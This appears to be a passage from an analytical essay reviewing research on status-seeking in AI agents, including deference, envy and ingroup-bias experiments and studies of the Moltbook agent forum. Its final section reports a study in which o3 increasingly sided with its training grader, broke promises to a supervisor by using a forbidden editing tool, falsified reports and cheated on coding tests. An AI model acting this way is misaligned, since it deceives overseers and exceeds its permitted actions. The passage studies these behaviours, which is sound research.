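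He also concludes that ability matters more than role, because GPT-3.5 Turbo deferred to the newer model far more often than GPT-4.1 nano deferred to its own copy. His figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that different models probably disagree more often than copies do, so both have more chances to defer. Two copies of one model probably often give the same rating, and a copy that already agrees with its partner cannot move towards it. When the two different models had equal roles, the newer one deferred about as often as the older one, which would be surprising if models deferred to ability. GPT-3.5 Turbo also deferred about equally often in every role, so it may have ignored the roles.

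The experiment measured deference to others, whereas a status drive would make an agent want others to defer to it. The senior copy had done nothing to gain its position and had no way to keep it. Barkett also did not test whether a model would defer differently to a human.

Authority can also develop among models when nobody assigns it. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a village of 18 agents over 30 rounds. Twelve agents belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no relatives. The agents discussed who should produce which of three goods, and then each decided on its own work. The study measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals.

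Authority remained unequal throughout. Agents that made more proposals had more authority, but talking a lot or being well off made no reliable difference. The link with proposals is partly automatic, since an agent that proposes nothing cannot have a proposal adopted. Families also mattered. When all the agents had similar skills, 34% of proposals stayed within a family and only 7% went from one family to the other.

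The designers had given the agents extra steps for reading each other's emotions, judging each other's conduct and updating how close they felt to each other. Without these steps, average authority fell by 39% to 70%, depending on the language model, and proposals between the families almost disappeared. So even in a simulation with no central authority, the hierarchy depended heavily on which parts of human psychology the designers had built in. The villagers were all AI agents, and as far as the design shows, none had a drive to be in charge.

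### Paying to keep a rival down

Envy is closer to rivalry than deference is, because an envious person may give something up to make someone else worse off. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models for envy. Each model chose among four options that gave points to itself and to another model. It could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after learning what the other model had supposedly chosen.

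In one version, the model could choose 5 points for itself and 7 for its peer, or 4 for itself and 2 for its peer. A model maximizing only its own points would choose the first option. In one published example, GPT-5 mini chose the second, and its explanation was that the first would leave it worse off than its peer. Under the formula for weighing rivals, the second option is better if a × w is above 0.25, because it gives the model one point fewer but improves its position relative to its peer by four points.

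Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose the second option every time in this version and justified it as good for both sides, although it left the peer five points worse off. Mistral Small also reliably chose it, and the researchers describe that model as consistently cooperative, so their labels seem to depend partly on the models' explanations. Other choices are harder to excuse. A Qwen model gave up four points to reduce its opponent's score after the opponent made an aggressive move. Llama 4 Maverick accepted losses to impose large ones on its peer.

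This looks like gap-based comparison, but it could also be ordinary competitive play, because the prompt described a 100-point evaluation and the models were told who was leading. A footballer can defend a one-goal lead without envying the other team. A better test would offer the same options without mentioning an evaluation or a lead, and check whether any model still accepted a loss to keep its peer behind.

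Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave the models four psychological questionnaires, adapted so that the rival was another model. On one of them, average scores for distress at being outperformed ranged from 4.73 to 6.73 out of 7. Grok 3 mini wrote, "I can't let another AI diminish my standing". When asked directly, however, models mostly denied being competitive in this way. On a questionnaire about envy at work, the models' answers to different items correlated in a very different pattern from people's, so the scores may not measure envy at all. The researchers acknowledge that models may report emotions they do not have.

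The study used other models as rivals partly because a model's behaviour towards a human might just reflect its training to follow instructions. This precaution is sensible, but it means the results can't show whether any of these models would give up points to stay ahead of a person.

### Agents, humans and arbitrary groups

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) did compare the two in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*. They used a method that the psychologist Henri Tajfel made famous in 1970, when he showed that people favour members of their own group even if the groups are arbitrary. Wang and colleagues described 64 AI agents as students at the same school. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one version, the middle column gave each student 12 points. From there, most steps to the left moved a point from one student to the other.

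The first condition split the agents into two groups at random. When dividing points between their own group and the other, agents chose column 4 on average, which gives 15 points to their own group and 9 to the other. In the second condition, all 64 agents formed one group, and the prompt described the other group as entirely human. The average choice was 6.7, close to an even split. Two other versions of the table, with different losses for the other group, gave the same pattern. Over repeated rounds, the bias between groups of agents grew, while the small differences in the human condition shrank.

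Despite the title, the agents treated humans more fairly than they treated other AIs, unless the researchers interfered with their beliefs about who was human. Although this recalls Hume's travellers, training is a more likely explanation than rivalry. Developers reward models for treating people well and have less reason to teach them fairness towards other models. Wang and colleagues similarly think that the bias comes from human text, and that a learned norm about humans suppresses it when an agent believes it is dealing with people.

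The result still counts against the idea that present-day models favor machines by default. It is weak evidence for any broader claim, because the points could not be exchanged for anything and the humans were imaginary. The choice of label in the prompt was enough to create or remove the bias.

Models can also disadvantage humans without reasoning about groups. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues gave models descriptions of products and scientific papers, and had them choose between versions written by humans and versions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly favoured the GPT versions. Laurito and colleagues warn that if AI agents make hiring or purchasing decisions, they may discriminate against humans in general.

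A later analysis of the same data, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found that the models shared a preference for machine-written text but had no detectable extra preference for their own. This does not fit a simple ranking of self above other AIs above humans. An earlier paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had reported that models recognise and favour their own writing, so whether they show this preference may depend on the task.

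An AI can prefer a style of writing without being loyal to the group that produces it, just as an editor who prefers tidy prose may publish mostly former journalists without caring what they used to do. That preference could still influence whom the AI admired. On Byrnes's desire-first route to pride, an AI that enjoyed a certain kind of writing might come to admire whoever produced it, which would mostly be other AIs.

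### Moltbook

Outside the laboratory, researchers have studied Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that opened on 28 January 2026. AI agents are supposed to do all the posting, commenting and voting while humans watch. Activity grew very rapidly in the first few weeks and then slowly declined, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), and few new agents joined after that. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) counts 172,737 agents and 2.19 million posts in 60 days. The most active 1% of agents wrote 32% of the posts, and 29% of agents posted exactly once.

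Attention was even more unequal than posting. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one member has nearly everything. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found a coefficient of 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes over the forum's first 12 days. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all interactions.

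Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook is more unequal than human platforms. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.935 for karma, the points an agent collects from votes, and describes Moltbook as more unequal than even the most unequal human platforms. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) finds that posts and comments are about as concentrated as on human platforms.

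Some agents' profiles suggest a status hierarchy on Moltbook. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) lists one agent that calls itself "The King of Moltbook" and another that is "speedrunning Moltbook karma". But attention can also become unequal without anyone wanting it. Price and colleagues found that accounts that joined early had collected far more upvotes, partly because they had more time to collect them. A forum that shows popular posts first will also make them more popular, even if the voters have no interest in rank.

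Most agents did not act as if they cared about their standing. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days, and found that 91% of agents that started a discussion never came back to it. A person worried about her reputation would at least check for replies. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Only 1,084 comments received a downvote, though rivals might be expected to criticise one another.

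The agents mostly did what their instructions required. By default, an agent's software fetches a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and works through it. The instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored such advice until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Barkett's models similarly needed a direct statement of whose judgement took precedence.

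People steered much of the rest. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that an agent's owner writes the files that determine its beliefs, manner and topics, and compares such an agent to a "programmable persona". *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), based on interviews with owners, credits humans with keeping the agents' output novel.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how much of the activity was autonomous. An autonomous agent tends to post at regular intervals because its software wakes it on a schedule, whereas a person can tell it to post at any moment. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average. Li treated a ratio below 0.5 as a sign that the agent was acting alone, and one above 1 as a sign that a person was stepping in. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced,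 with the rest in between.

Irregular posting could have other causes, such as an unreliable computer. But when a security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and the agents with irregular timing came back first. This is some evidence that people were paying attention to those agents. The breach also revealed that roughly 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have.

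In Moltbook's first days, some agents published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, and news media around the world reported on them. Li traced six of the themes that spread most widely, and none of them began with a clearly autonomous agent. Some of the people behind them may have been seeking attention from other people. The manifestos would be some evidence that AIs turn against humans when they meet each other if AIs had written them on their own.

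### Whose judgement counts

A language model has something closer to an audience in training than it does on Moltbook. In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing models learn to please their grader, much as Byrnes feared an AGI would learn to please Hugh.

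The researchers trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents about what different authorities preferred. They kept the grader's wishes out of the prompt because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and give the answer it thinks the testers want. One copy of a model learned that the grader liked single quotation marks in computer code and that users liked double ones, and a second copy learned the opposite. If each copy then used the marks it believed the grader liked, the model was siding with the grader over users.

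The researchers applied this to four stages of a single training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later stages sided more with the grader against each of the others. The balance between any two of the other authorities changed comparatively little.

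Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In one version, the documents had described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. Late in training, o3 broke its promise 87% of the time in the first version and 9% in the second. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The odds of a broken promise were therefore about 68 times as high in the first version as in the second late in training, but only about twice as high early on. A second test, in which the model had to falsify reports to succeed, showed a similar pattern.

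These results come from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and on some of the tasks the increase was small or uncertain. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. In another experiment, however, a different model (gpt-oss-120b) also became much more sensitive to the grader after training that taught it to cheat on coding tests. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, showed internal signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

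If a model has an audience in this sense, it may be the grader used in training rather than the model's users or developers. The grader can be a simple program or another AI. Engineers design it, but the model learns to do whatever the grader rewards, which may include things the engineers never wanted.

Seeking a high score is different from wanting esteem. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself, or only to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Their test does not distinguish between the two, so it cannot show whether a model has a status drive or only a calculated interest in status.
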